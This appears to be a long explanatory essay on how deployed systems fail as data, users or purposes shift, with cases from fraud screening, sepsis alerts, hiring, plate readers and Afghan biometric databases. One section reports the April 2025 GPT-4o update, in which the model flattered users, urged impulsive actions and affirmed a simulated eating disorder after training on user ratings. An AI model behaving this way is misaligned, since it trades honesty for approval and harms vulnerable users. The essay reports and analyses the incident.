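A label is the true answer for a case, such as a surveyor's report on a home. Label shift and concept drift overlap, because when bad homes become more or less common, the probability that a home with ten complaints is bad also changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates the two by testing for label shift first and looking for concept drift only if there is none. Testing for concept drift requires labels from after deployment, which are slow and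 expensive to collect.

If younger tenants find the app easier than the telephone and complain more, while older tenants stop complaining, the distribution of counts across the city could stay the same. No program that reads only the counts could then detect the change. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that works without labels. The paper treats new data as normal if the inputs follow the same distribution as before, and calibrates the monitor so that it rarely raises an alarm on normal data. When only p(y | x) changes, meaning that the same inputs now have different correct answers, the data still count as normal. The monitor will therefore usually raise no alarm, however many of the model's answers are wrong.

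Input monitors also raise false alarms. For example, the city's purchase of older blocks would change the counts a lot without harming the ranking. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, concludes that nobody can estimate how much a model has deteriorated on new, unlabelled data without further assumptions.

### A fraud screen that meets both its requirements

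Suppose a benefits agency buys software to screen claims for fraud. The contract requires the screen to flag 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of honest ones. At approval, about one claim in ten is fraudulent. The agency then starts to check identities when people register, and fraud falls to one claim in a hundred. The table shows the average results for 1,000 claimants if the screen flags exactly 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones throughout.

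| | Fraud at 10% | Fraud at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 10 |
| Honest claims | 900 | 990 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Honest claims flagged | 45 | 49.5 |
| All claims flagged | 135 | 58.5 |
| Share of flagged claimants who are guilty | 67% | 15% |

With p as the share of claims that are fraudulent, the last row comes from Bayes' rule:

share guilty = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

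Neither requirement depends on p, so the screen meets both whatever p is. The number of honest people flagged hardly changes, from 45 to about 50, but they used to be a third of all those flagged and are now more than five sixths. If officials suspend payments as soon as the screen flags a claim, most suspensions now fall on honest people. The harm depends on that rule, which may have seemed reasonable when the agency adopted it.

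Real systems produce similar figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 per cent of the sepsis cases and did not flag 87.6 per cent of the other patients, yet only 14.5 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one.

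The agency could notice the fall in fraud without investigating any claims. If p is the fraudulent share of all claims, the flagged share, F, equals 0.05 + 0.85p, so p = (F − 0.05) / 0.85. When F drops from 13.5 to 5.85 per cent, the formula shows that fraud has fallen from 10 to 1 per cent of claims. Black box shift estimation works on this principle.

But the formula relies on fraudulent claims looking the way they always have. Suppose instead that fraud stays at 10 per cent and fraudsters learn which details trigger a flag, so that the screen catches only 13.5 of every 100 fraudulent claims. With the 45 honest claimants who are also flagged, the total is again 58.5 flags per 1,000 claims. The agency's dashboard would look the same in both cases, though in the first fraud has nearly disappeared and in the second 86.5 fraudulent claims per 1,000 go through undetected. In the second case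 the screen no longer meets its first requirement, but it would still pass the original acceptance test because that test contains only old-style fraud.

Investigators could tell the two cases apart by checking 100 unflagged claims at random. If fraud has fallen, they should find about 0.1 frauds on average, and if fraudsters have adapted, about nine. This works only if a careful investigation reveals whether a claim is fraudulent, and it means investigating people nobody suspects.

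Guessing the wrong type of shift can do harm in medicine too. If engineers mistake covariate shift for a change in how common a disease is and adjust the model accordingly, they can worsen its calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities match what happens. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues on this problem.

### Hospital data during and after the first COVID-19 wave

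The patients in US hospitals changed suddenly in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model at hospitals in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used the same alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

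Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the hospitals' daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, while their number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9.4 to 20.5 per cent. The University of Michigan paused its alerts that April after nurses reported that there were too many.

Some of this change was social. Hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which kept many low-risk patients away, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues say these two causes can explain the higher share of patients with alerts, but they did not measure them separately. Their figures do allow a rough limit on the effect of the first. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a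 share of 14.4 per cent. The emptier wards can therefore account for at most about 5 of the 11 percentage points. The rest, along with the whole rise in the number of alerts, must come from sicker patients, many of them presumably with the new virus.

The study is evidence of a large covariate shift and a heavier load on nurses. It did not measure the model's accuracy, so it does not show whether an alert became a worse sign of sepsis. Even correct alerts may have been less useful than before, because many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

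Epic has since replaced that model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the version released in 2022 on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version did better than the original at every site. But to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. These differences are between places rather than over time, but they suggest how much a score's meaning depends on the setting in which it is used.

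The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the score reflected their judgement. If their prescribing habits changed, the same score could mean something different even for identical patients.

The Toronto study offers more direct evidence about doctors' behaviour. In it, how often staff ordered a test mattered more than which version of the test the laboratory ran. Subasri and colleagues trained a model on the records of patients at seven hospitals to predict death within two weeks. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to one who survives, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At one hospital, staff began to run fewer of two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The data shifted, and AUROC for patients with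 respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. When two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive version of a third test, troponin, the researchers detected no shift.

Subasri and colleagues also looked for a shift in the data during the pandemic, using a monitor that needed no labels. It found none over the pandemic as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A monitor that averages over a long period can therefore miss a short but important change.

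### Cover letters after generative AI

Employers learn something from a cover letter partly because it takes effort to write. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others, so that only able people find it worthwhile. Generative AI made it easy for everyone to write a well-tailored letter.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. The researchers used a language model to grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the job, and gave extra weight to tailoring. They used click data to estimate how long each worker spent on an application.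 Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half.

In that earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about proposal quality, because better proposals took more time to write, and workers who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only a $14.85 price cut, and a higher score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

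The proposals had improved, with the average score rising from 5.16 before ChatGPT to 7.50 in 2024, and to 11.88 for those written with the tool. Scores also varied more than before, so employers did not lose interest on account of the proposals all looking the same. Anyone monitoring the inputs would have noticed a change but could easily have concluded that the applicants were getting better.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing the signal affects hiring by building a mathematical model of the market from the earlier data and simulating a world in which letters give employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not simply compete on price. The simulation removed the signal completely, whereas real employers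 in 2024 still gave letters some weight.

The observed effects were milder. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used eight months of data from the same website, covering the launch of the writing tool. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51.8 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had used it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 per cent. This may favour established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but they call this result preliminary, and eight months is a short time.

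Human employers chose the workers in both studies, and those with recent hiring experience adjusted the most. Neither study tested an automated screen. Software that had learned from 2021 hires to reward tailored letters would not adjust by itself. It would keep giving them high scores, as its specification required, after they had stopped predicting good work.

### New slang and coded words

Language changes over time, and sometimes people change it on purpose to get past a filter. Suppose users start insulting members of a minority by calling them the name of a fruit. A filter trained on last year's posts lets the insults through. If the platform then bans the word, the filter also removes recipes that use it. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes how systems that rely on fixed word lists miss new slurs and flag harmless posts as vocabulary shifts.

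Systems that learn from examples have the same weakness. According to *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, Florio and colleagues (2020) and Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found that hate-speech classifiers performed much worse on posts from long before or after the training period. *Hatevolution* (2025) tests 20 language models for this weakness. One experiment tracks their performance as the meanings and topics of hate speech change from year to year, and another substitutes newly coined words while keeping the meaning of a sentence the same.

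A platform that re-tests its filter on old posts will not discover this problem, because the words in those posts still have their old meanings. New examples are quicker to label in moderation than in hiring, because a person who knows the new slang can label a post in seconds, while an employer has to wait until the job is finished to find out whether a worker was any good.

### When retraining works and when it does not

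Often these changes are ordinary drift, and retraining the model on recent data is the remedy. A classifier can learn the new meaning of the fruit's name from enough labelled examples of recent posts. In Toronto, updating the mortality model whenever the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

Some models barely need retraining. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used records from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017. When tested on patients from 2018, every model had an AUROC above 0.85, including the one trained on data from 2008. The condition of a patient in intensive care probably depends less on custom than the way people write cover letters does.

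However, AUROC can hide a decline in performance. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 data from one hospital in Western Australia to predict which emergency patients would need a bed. They then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training, but its average error in the number of beds needed each day grew from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but bed managers need the total number of beds, and the model's probabilities no longer added up to the right total.

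Retraining every three or six months cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, but the error still rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues point out that each round of retraining used all the earlier data, so a large recent change may have carried little weight. Using only recent data would give new patterns more influence but leave fewer examples to learn from. Designing a model to withstand drift isn't a general solution either. When Nguyen and colleagues tried such a model on 14 datasets, every shift that had been harmful remained harmful, and results on three datasets got worse.

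In the fraud example, retraining may not make the screen's flags as reliable as they were. Suppose officials want two-thirds of flagged claimants to be guilty again, with fraud at 1 per cent and the screen still catching 90 per cent of it. The screen could then wrongly flag no more than about one in 220 honest claims, instead of one in 20. Whether any model can do that depends on how different honest and fraudulent claims look, which newer data may not change. The agency might have to accept catching less fraud, or stop suspending payments because of a flag alone.

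Retraining cannot help when the input x carries no information about the fact y, that is, when p(y | x) = p(y). No rule based on x can then do better than guessing from how common y is. A hiring model retrained on letters that no longer predict good work would, at best, learn to ignore them. It would need a different source of information, such as a short trial job. The time a worker spends on an application still predicted five-star work in 2024, and the website can measure it. But if the website began to rank workers by time spent, they could leave the page open to raise their rank, and the measure would become unreliable.

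Retraining also depends on recent, accurate labels. If the benefits agency investigates only flagged claims, its new training data contain none of the fraud that the screen misses, and a retrained model will learn the old patterns again. Hospital labels also miss cases. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a case that no doctor treated did not count as sepsis.

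Finally, someone has to install the improved model. Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

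## When users, operators or purposes change

The fraud screen and the hiring filter did harm because their answers had become less reliable, but a system can also do harm when its answers are correct. Suppose the housing office's ranking is accurate, and the city's planners start using it to choose blocks for demolition. Tenants who complained to get a new boiler would then have helped put their own homes on the demolition list, and making the ranking more accurate would not protect them.

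### What function creep means

Function creep is the usual name for the spread of a system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, the system must start doing a different kind of thing, but so gradually that it seems to be doing more of the same. People who call a change function creep are demanding a debate that the small steps avoided, so the label does not prove that the new use is wrong.

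Writers disagree about what drives surveillance creep. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen contrast the view that surveillance technology spreads through society by a logic of its own with the account of Dahl and Sætnan (2009), who attribute the spread to creative users. If users cause the spread, a system's makers can at least make some uses harder than others.

Three kinds of change need different remedies.

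| Change | In the housing office | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| New lawful use | Planners use the ranking to choose blocks for demolition | Whoever decides which departments get access |
| Forbidden use | A clerk looks up where a former partner lives | A manager who checks the search records |
| New controller | The city sells its homes, and the database with them, to a company that wants to evict tenants who complain | The city, but only before the sale |

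Stricter enforcement would stop the clerk but not the planners, who are breaking no rule. After the sale, the new owner makes the rules.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

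The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

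| Check before release | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | Did not block the release |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

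The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favourable measurements. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured what users liked, which the new training signal had taught the model to produce.

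OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update broke a stated requirement that no release test covered. The model's flattery would have been a fault even if nobody's habits had changed.

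But OpenAI's explanation also involved its users. It said one of its biggest lessons was fully recognising how many people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. If that is right, a missing test mattered far more for people deciding whether to leave a marriage than for people who wanted help with spreadsheets.

### Whether ChatGPT's users had changed

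*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question and is based on OpenAI's records. It used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Six of the seven authors worked for OpenAI.

| | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day on consumer plans | 451 million | 2,627 million |
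| Share unrelated to paid work | 53% | 73% |
| Share expressing views or feelings without asking for anything | Just under 8% | 13.8% |

Messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1,911 million a day. The mix of messages changed mainly because existing users changed what they did, and less because new users arrived with other interests. This supports the claim that purposes shifted, but it is weaker evidence of a shift towards personal advice, because non-work messages include recipes and the "expressing" category includes greetings and small talk.

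The category closest to OpenAI's statement, "relationships and personal reflection", made up only 1.9 per cent of messages. Chatterji and colleagues give this figure for the whole period, so it does not show whether the share was rising. At June 2025 volumes, though, 1.9 per cent would be about 50 million messages a day. Even if the share stayed constant, the number of these messages would have grown almost sixfold in a year.

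The true share may be higher. The sample leaves out people under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and conversations that users deleted. Users are likely to delete intimate conversations. Health questions also fall under a different category, practical guidance.

Surveys give much larger figures because they count people instead of messages. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 24 per cent of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its chatbot Claude are emotional.

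These figures are compatible. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each, and 25 of them send eight messages each about a personal problem. A quarter of the people have sought support, but only 200 of the 10,000 messages, or 2 per cent, concern it. The number of people is more useful for judging possible harm, since one bad answer at a bad moment may be enough. Some people also ask often. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 per cent of the 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, though such a small group may not be typical.

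The best evidence of a trend comes from outside OpenAI. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. The study dates the turning point to about 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o and nearly a year before the faulty update. Posts about attachment to the chatbot peaked at 3.8 per cent in April 2025, though the update may have contributed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined people's own chat histories and found that they treated ChatGPT as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, but gradually did so more. These companion conversations often concerned mental health. Forum posts overrepresent enthusiasts, and few people hand over their chat histories, but both sources suggest that people increasingly use ChatGPT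 for emotional support or companionship.

The move away from work continued after the update. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) cites OpenAI data showing a steady decline in work-related messages on consumer accounts from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, within six months of signing up, users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. This count is cumulative and can never fall, which makes the doubling less striking.

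ChatGPT's users changed gradually and visibly. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance, and in March 2025 its researchers had published a study with MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT. OpenAI admits that such work had not yet become part of its release process. The changed model was the immediate cause of the harm, because restoring the old version removed the excess flattery even though people kept asking for personal advice. The change in use made such flattery more dangerous, so a test that OpenAI had never urgently needed became essential.

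OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI has since done some of this. The safety testing document released with GPT-5 in August 2025 included sycophancy results, and that October the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases. These tests cover the use that OpenAI had not prepared for. Somebody has to keep watching what people ask for to notice the next one, and the company acknowledges that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

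### Licence-plate readers and immigration enforcement

A camera that reads number plates works the same way no matter who uses its data. Flock Safety, a US company founded in 2017, sells such cameras to police forces, schools, shops and neighbourhood associations. Its software makes each passing car searchable by plate, make, colour and details such as bumper stickers. The company promotes its cameras with stories of stolen cars and missing pensioners. Rankin and Lauer (2026) explain in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better…* that thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share the data across jurisdictions.

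In 2025 some of those searches began to serve the federal government's deportation campaign. The most detailed evidence comes from *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR). The center asked 48 law enforcement agencies in Washington state for their Flock records and obtained some from 35. It found three routes into the data.

| Route | How it works | What the records contain |
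|---|---|---|
| Front door | A local agency shares its data directly with the US Border Patrol | At least eight agencies did so at some point in 2025 |
| Back door | The Border Patrol searches the data of a department that has not explicitly agreed | Searches of at least ten police departments between May and August 2025 |
| Side door | A local officer runs a search for a federal agency | Thousands by agencies in other states, and one clear case for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) by an agency in Washington |

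Flock's software prompts officers for a reason for each search and records it in an audit log. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. Washington restricts police from helping with civil immigration enforcement, and UWCHR believes these searches almost certainly broke the law. Two weeks earlier, a user at a Texas sheriff's office had entered "had an abortion, search for female" for a search that included cameras in Washington, which protects abortion as a fundamental right. An officer can therefore run a search that is lawful where they work but that the cameras' owners would have forbidden.

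Some purposes changed while the settings stayed the same. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency, had mainly pursued crimes such as drug trafficking and child exploitation. From January 2025 the government reportedly diverted about 90 per cent of its investigations division to help with deportations. When police in the city of Kent searched Flock data that year with the reason "HSI assist", they may have been helping with either criminal investigations or deportations. A police chief's agreement to help HSI, made for trafficking cases, could now also mean helping with deportations.

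The logs are good evidence that officers ran searches for immigration enforcement, but they do not reliably show how many. Officers describe searches in their own words, and many wrote only "investigation", so counting the word "immigration" misses searches by officers who were vague or careful. The logs also do not record what a search found, so they cannot show how many people ICE arrested as a result.

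Later reports describe the same practice elsewhere. RSN's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown* reports that audit logs from Texas school districts also contain immigration-related searches, which several police leaders acknowledged running to help the Department of Homeland Security. *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026), from the campaign site Ban the Cams, counts 38 such searches by Florida's wildlife police in January 2026. ICE can also find drivers without anyone typing a search. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that police agencies compare passing plates with a watch list that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf.

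Agencies have also used Flock's system for purposes other than immigration enforcement. Techdirt reports that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Stop Flock's *Articles & Evidence*, a list of articles kept by opponents of the cameras, includes the case of a police officer in Georgia who reportedly used Flock footage to ticket a motorcyclist for holding a phone, although the company had said that its readers do not enforce traffic rules.

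Flock has answered that its customers decide whether to share data, which its chief executive called "a local decision" in June 2025. Two months later, after journalists in Colorado found that the border agency had been searching the data of police who had not meant to share it, the company disclosed a pilot programme with the agency. It admitted that it had "communicated poorly" and given inaccurate information, and moved federal users into a separate category. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) states that ICE has no direct access to its cameras or data, but ICE could still get data through local police. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that ICE, which cannot buy access from Flock, has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions.

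In August 2026 the company went further and shortened the standard time it keeps data from 30 days to seven. By January 2027, police will have to tie each search to a case number, and software that looks for abnormal searches will lock out suspicious users until somebody reviews them. A city will also be able to refuse outside searches for particular kinds of offence, including immigration. Rankin and Lauer report that the American Civil Liberties Union called the shorter period a possible step in the right direction and most of the other changes "retreads" of inadequate measures. Chuck Wexler, who heads a research group for police executives, expected more from individual police departments' policies than from the company's changes.

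Many cities, including Austin, Syracuse, Berkeley and Evanston, cancelled or suspended contracts in 2025. Evanston also covered up cameras that the company had reinstalled. DeFlock, a group that opposes the technology, counts more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that have cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras since the start of 2026. Some states had already restricted the sharing of plate data. California bars police from sharing it across state lines, and Illinois requires outside agencies to promise in writing that they will not use its data to enforce other states' abortion or immigration laws. UWCHR cites research suggesting that agencies regularly violate both laws. Washington had no such law in 2025. According to an anonymous campaign site, Fuck Flock, it has since adopted one that limits storage to 21 days and bans use for immigration enforcement.

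### The biometric databases in Afghanistan

Flock's customers could cancel their contracts, but the Afghan government and its foreign backers lost control of whole databases at once when the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021. The databases held fingerprints, iris scans and photographs that the government and its backers had collected from millions of Afghans over two decades.

One of the most sensitive databases was the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, introduced in 2016 to stop commanders from drawing salaries for soldiers who did not exist. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2021 that it held about half a million records on soldiers and police, each with at least 40 entries. These included the names of a recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for him. One person familiar with the system knew of no policy for deleting records, even after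 someone left the service.

The entry used to verify that a soldier was real and should be paid was now proof that he had fought the Taliban. This was mission harm, because the countries that paid for the system had built it to support the Afghan forces, and it could now help the Taliban find those forces. It was also societal harm, because it exposed uncles and elders who had never been paid by the army and might not have known their names were in the database.

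How much of this danger became actual harm is less certain.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before they took power, Taliban fighters used a fingerprint scanner to find members of the security forces | Afghan officials and witnesses described this after fighters stopped buses near Kunduz in 2016 and killed about a dozen passengers |
| The Taliban captured US handheld scanners in 2021 | The Intercept reported this that August, citing a US special operations official and former military personnel |
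| The Taliban took biometric data from people they detained after the takeover | A former commander told Human Rights Watch, in a report of March 2022, that they had taken his fingerprints and scanned his eyes |
| The Taliban used the abandoned databases to select people for reprisals | Widely feared, and Taliban members claimed to have access, but these reports do not trace a particular killing to a match in the databases |

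A captured scanner is also less useful without the central database it was meant to query, and the US military's main database was in the United States. The Afghan ministries' systems were the greater worry, because the Taliban now occupied the ministry buildings.

Reprisals followed the Taliban takeover, and the United Nations mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 160 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces in the first ten months. But neighbours, informers and paper files could also have identified the victims, so it is unclear how much the databases contributed. Fear of the databases did harm whether or not the Taliban searched them, because people who believed they could be identified had reason to stay in hiding.

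### Whether the new user alone is to blame

In each of these cases, one could argue that the technology was fine and somebody misused it. If a police officer uses a plate reader to follow a former girlfriend, the officer is at fault. The Washington Post found nearly 50 instances in which authorities had charged police officers with unauthorised use of Flock cameras or accused them of it, many involving the tracking of partners or relatives. In August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees over unauthorised searches it had discovered through Flock's audit function. Ordinary discipline can deal with much of this deliberate misuse.

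The reply fits the other cases less well. People who asked ChatGPT about their marriages were not misusing it. Police who help ICE in states that allow it are following their own rules. The Taliban are responsible for whatever they did with the Afghan records, but that does not explain why a payroll held the names of village elders.

How much blame the designers should share depends partly on what they could have foreseen. There is strong evidence that misuse of the plate readers was foreseeable. The criminologist Ian Adams told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have predicted private "curiosity searches", because older police databases had the same problem. UWCHR had warned in December 2022 that plate readers could be used for immigration enforcement and to prosecute abortion. In Afghanistan, the builders of the payroll system were working during a war against the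 Taliban, who later took it over, and the Kunduz attack happened in the year the system started. OpenAI had its own research on emotional reliance. The diversion of HSI's staff, or at least its scale, was harder to predict.

Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and many other predictions about these systems presumably never came true. But a designer could have seen the risk by asking what the least trustworthy person who might plausibly get access could do with the data, without knowing that the Taliban would win or that deportations would increase. The answer depends largely on what data the system collects, how long it keeps the data and who can search it.

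The number of stored records is roughly the number of cameras, times the cars each one sees in a day, times the number of days records are kept. A camera that sees 5,000 cars a day has 150,000 records on file under a 30-day rule and 35,000 under a seven-day rule, a cut of 77 per cent. The seven-day rule protects against anyone who wants to reconstruct a person's movements over the past month. It would not have affected the two "ICE" searches in Yakima County, which covered little more than the previous 24 hours, and it cannot affect a watch list that software checks as each car passes.

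Sharing matters more for those. An officer who can search only one town's cameras learns only when a car was in that town, whereas the Yakima searches covered 89 networks. UWCHR found just three agencies with no sign of back-door or side-door searches, and suggests that their common feature was limiting access to agencies within the state. The evidence for this is weak. For one of the three, Kittitas County, the researchers had only one month of logs, and their own table lists organisations outside Washington among its sharing partners. The police departments in Renton and Prosser listed no partners outside the state, yet the Border Patrol searched their data anyway. A restriction protects people only if the software enforces what the settings page displays, and Flock's customers could not check this independently.

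The Afghan payroll shows why it matters what data a system collects. To catch a commander who invents soldiers, a paymaster needs an identifier that cannot be reused for a second soldier, such as a fingerprint, but not the names of elders or the records of people who left years ago. Storing data on portable devices added another risk. In 2022 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that they had bought a used US military scanner on eBay for $68 and found names, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on its memory card.

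Such limits have drawbacks. Police lose evidence when a victim reports a crime after the data has been deleted, so Flock will let them keep records tied to a case for longer. A payroll that officials can erase in an hour is safer from a conquering army but easier for a corrupt official to destroy. Neither drawback justifies keeping everything about everyone and sharing it by default. The person who runs a harmful search is responsible for running it, and the people who chose the defaults share responsibility for how much it can find. Whether they also share legal liability depends on how the law treats foreseeable misuse.

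## When the system's own spread changes society

The plate readers and the Afghan payroll became more dangerous when new people gained access to them or existing users found new uses for them. A system can also do harm when enough people start using it, even if they are the same kind of people and use it for the same purpose. Developers often test a system on a small scale, where it barely affects its surroundings. Widespread use can change those surroundings so much that the test results no longer apply.

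### Two roads and one app

Suppose commuters can drive into a city by two roads. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. When drivers split evenly, A takes 60 minutes and B takes 30, so the average journey is 45 minutes.

A company now releases an app whose only requirement is to send each user by the faster road. B is faster as long as anyone still drives on A, so the app sends every user to B. The table shows what happens as the app spreads, assuming drivers without it continue to split evenly.

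| Drivers using the app | Drivers on road B | Journey with the app | Average journey without it | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 30 min | 45 min | 45 min |
| 20% | 60% | 36 min | 48 min | 45.6 min |
| 50% | 75% | 45 min | 52.5 min | 48.75 min |
| 80% | 90% | 54 min | 57 min | 54.6 min |
| All | 100% | 60 min | (nobody) | 60 min |

The app meets its requirement in every row, since even when everyone is on B, no driver could save time by switching to A. If x is the share of drivers on B, the average journey takes 60(1 − x) + 60x² minutes, which is lowest when x is one half. The app moves drivers away from that split because it counts the time each user saves but not the delay that user causes everyone else on B.

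Comparing users with non-users would not reveal the harm. At 50 per cent adoption, users arrive 7.5 minutes sooner than non-users, even though users' journeys take as long as the average journey did before the app existed. The company could truthfully advertise a time saving until everyone used the app.

The economist Arthur Pigou described a similar pair of roads in 1920. An app designed to minimise average travel time would have to send half its users down a road that takes twice as long, and those users would have good reason to ignore it. The city could instead charge a toll on B equal to what drivers would pay to save 30 minutes, which would make the two roads equally attractive when traffic is evenly split.

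### Navigation apps in Florence, Milan and Rome

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities using GPS records of real car trips. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings, and raised the share of drivers following these routes from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge of the city.

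| Result in heavy traffic | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
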